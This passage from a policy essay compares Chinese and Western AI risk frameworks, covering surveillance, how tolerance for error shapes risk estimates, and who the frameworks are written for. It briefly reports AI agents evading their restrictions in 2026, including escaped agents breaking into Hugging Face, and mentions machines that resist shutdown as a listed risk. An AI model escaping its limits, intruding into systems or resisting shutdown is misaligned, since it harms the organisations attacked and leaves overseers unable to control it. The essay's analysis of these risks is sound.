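| A chatbot accurately describes the Tiananmen killings | List the answer as a harm | Leave it out | Values |
| Police software picks families to investigate by their electricity use | Leave it out | Ban it in the EU; a general concern about civil liberties in the US | Values, perhaps institutions |
| A foreign government cuts off an AI developer's chips | List it | Treat it as trade or industrial policy | Threat models, since China is the likelier target |
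| A companion app pleads with a lonely adult to stay online every night | List it and ban the design | List over-reliance, but ban the design only in some cases | Mixed |

If a hotel chain, rather than the police, were watching its guests, Chinese drafters would probably object too, since China already bans facial recognition equipment in hotel rooms. They would surely object more strongly if a foreign intelligence agency were doing the watching. Chinese drafters therefore do regard surveillance as a harm, but they disagree with Europe about whether the state's own surveillance belongs on a list of harms.

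There is already something close to a shared record of escaped agents, since both American and Chinese models evaded their restrictions in the summer of 2026. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) notes that Chinese researchers and policymakers have acknowledged the risks. She wants direct channels for American and Chinese companies and researchers to share safety information, which would add much more to that record.

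Even so, people can agree on the category and learn different lessons from the incident. Escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face that July. The company said it used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to analyse the intrusion after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Chinese developers can cite this as evidence that open models help defenders, while American critics can reply that anyone can modify and redistribute such a model with little oversight. Both points are true, and neither is a reason to drop escaped agents from a taxonomy.

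The experiment's main weakness is that it assumes everyone accepts the facts. Beijing disputes much of what Western researchers report about Xinjiang, so the two sides might keep arguing over what happened and never reveal a disagreement about values. The companies involved also decide which incidents to publish, and most Chinese developers release few safety reports.

### Values inside a probability

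Threat models and values are harder to separate than the table suggests, because a choice about which mistakes to tolerate can look like an estimate of risk. Hine and Floridi cite research suggesting that Chinese surveillance systems favour recall (the share of real cases caught) over precision (the share of flagged cases that are real).

Imagine a city of a million people, 100 of whom are planning violence. The police can run their software on one of two settings:

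| Setting | People flagged | Planners caught | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 10,000 | 95 | 9,905 |
| Narrow | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The broad setting catches 45 more planners and flags 9,855 more innocent people, or 219 for each extra planner. Two police chiefs could agree on all these numbers and still choose different settings. If the chief who chose the broad setting then called 10,000 residents "high-risk", the label would mostly reflect the chief's priorities, even though it would sound like a finding about the residents.

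NIST and the EU's Code treat speculative risks in opposite ways, which suggests that the same thing happens between Western documents. How much evidence drafters require before listing a risk depends partly on whether they would rather miss a real danger or list one that turns out not to exist.

A Chinese official could use this point to argue that the political entries rest on a forecast that uncensored chatbots would lead to unrest, which nobody wants. The forecast may be sincere, and evidence could in principle disprove it. But it can't justify all the entries, because an answer can harm "the national image" without causing unrest.

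### Who the frameworks are written for

All of this assumes that the people who wrote the lists believe what they wrote. If TC260 added loss of control mainly to impress foreign governments, the convergence would be weak evidence that Chinese and Western threat models are similar.

Sheehan and Singer examine this question for Framework 2.0. On the international side, they cite TC260's stated aim of building consensus among governments. Both editions came with an official English translation, and the second calls for countries to share information about threats.

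Sheehan and Singer find the evidence for a domestic purpose stronger. The first framework had already led to Chinese technical standards. TC260 released the second during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week. At the UN meetings, China launched a different initiative to spread the use of AI. They conclude that the framework mainly gives the Chinese bureaucracy a plan for new standards, while offering other countries an example to follow.

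Framework 3.0 fits this reading, with a somewhat stronger international element. China Daily reported that it too came out at Cybersecurity Week, during the opening ceremony in Jinan. The officials and experts CNR quoted spoke mostly about domestic testing and compliance, and Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies called it a practical reference for global governance only at the end. But the document contains a full English version, proposes work on common norms for catastrophic AI risks, and calls for a global framework built partly through the World AI Cooperation Organization. It also came out shortly before Xi's September visit to the White House.

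If there is a foreign audience, it may be developing countries rather than Washington. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that Chinese scholars complain of "stigmatisation" by the West, and that many advise working with developing countries instead. Li likewise emphasised helping the Global South to build its AI capacity. Governments there may care more about access to AI than about machines that resist shutdown, so a wish to impress them would not easily explain several paragraphs about such machines. The entry accusing "certain countries" of cutting off chips suits this audience much better.

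Siddiqui and colleagues also provide a check on the diplomatic explanation, because they left out international declarations to see what each country told its own people. They still found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. However, their documents date from 2024 or earlier, and they found much less discussion of AI that evades human control in the Chinese documents than in the American ones.

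### How much the West disagrees with itself

"Western values" may also be too loose a term to explain the differences. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) compares the separate aims of the EU and the United States. Qi goes further and groups China with the EU, because both tend to rate data and ethical risks as high, while the United States relies more on voluntary frameworks and industry's own rules.

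The history of data transfers supports Qi. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, because American protections fell short of European law. A replacement followed in 2023, after the United States had strengthened its protections. Differences in values don't always prevent an agreement, since a government can change its practices without changing its values. The EU and the United States still disagreed, so a simple division between China and the West is misleading, at least on privacy.

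The American government's position on labour has differed more between two presidents than the European and Chinese lists do on many technical risks. Someone comparing only Biden's order with TC260's first framework might have concluded that concern for workers was a Western value, and a year later might have concluded the opposite.

Political content is different. European and American drafters disagree about privacy, how much to regulate and how much evidence a risk needs, but neither group lists peaceful criticism of the government as a harm.
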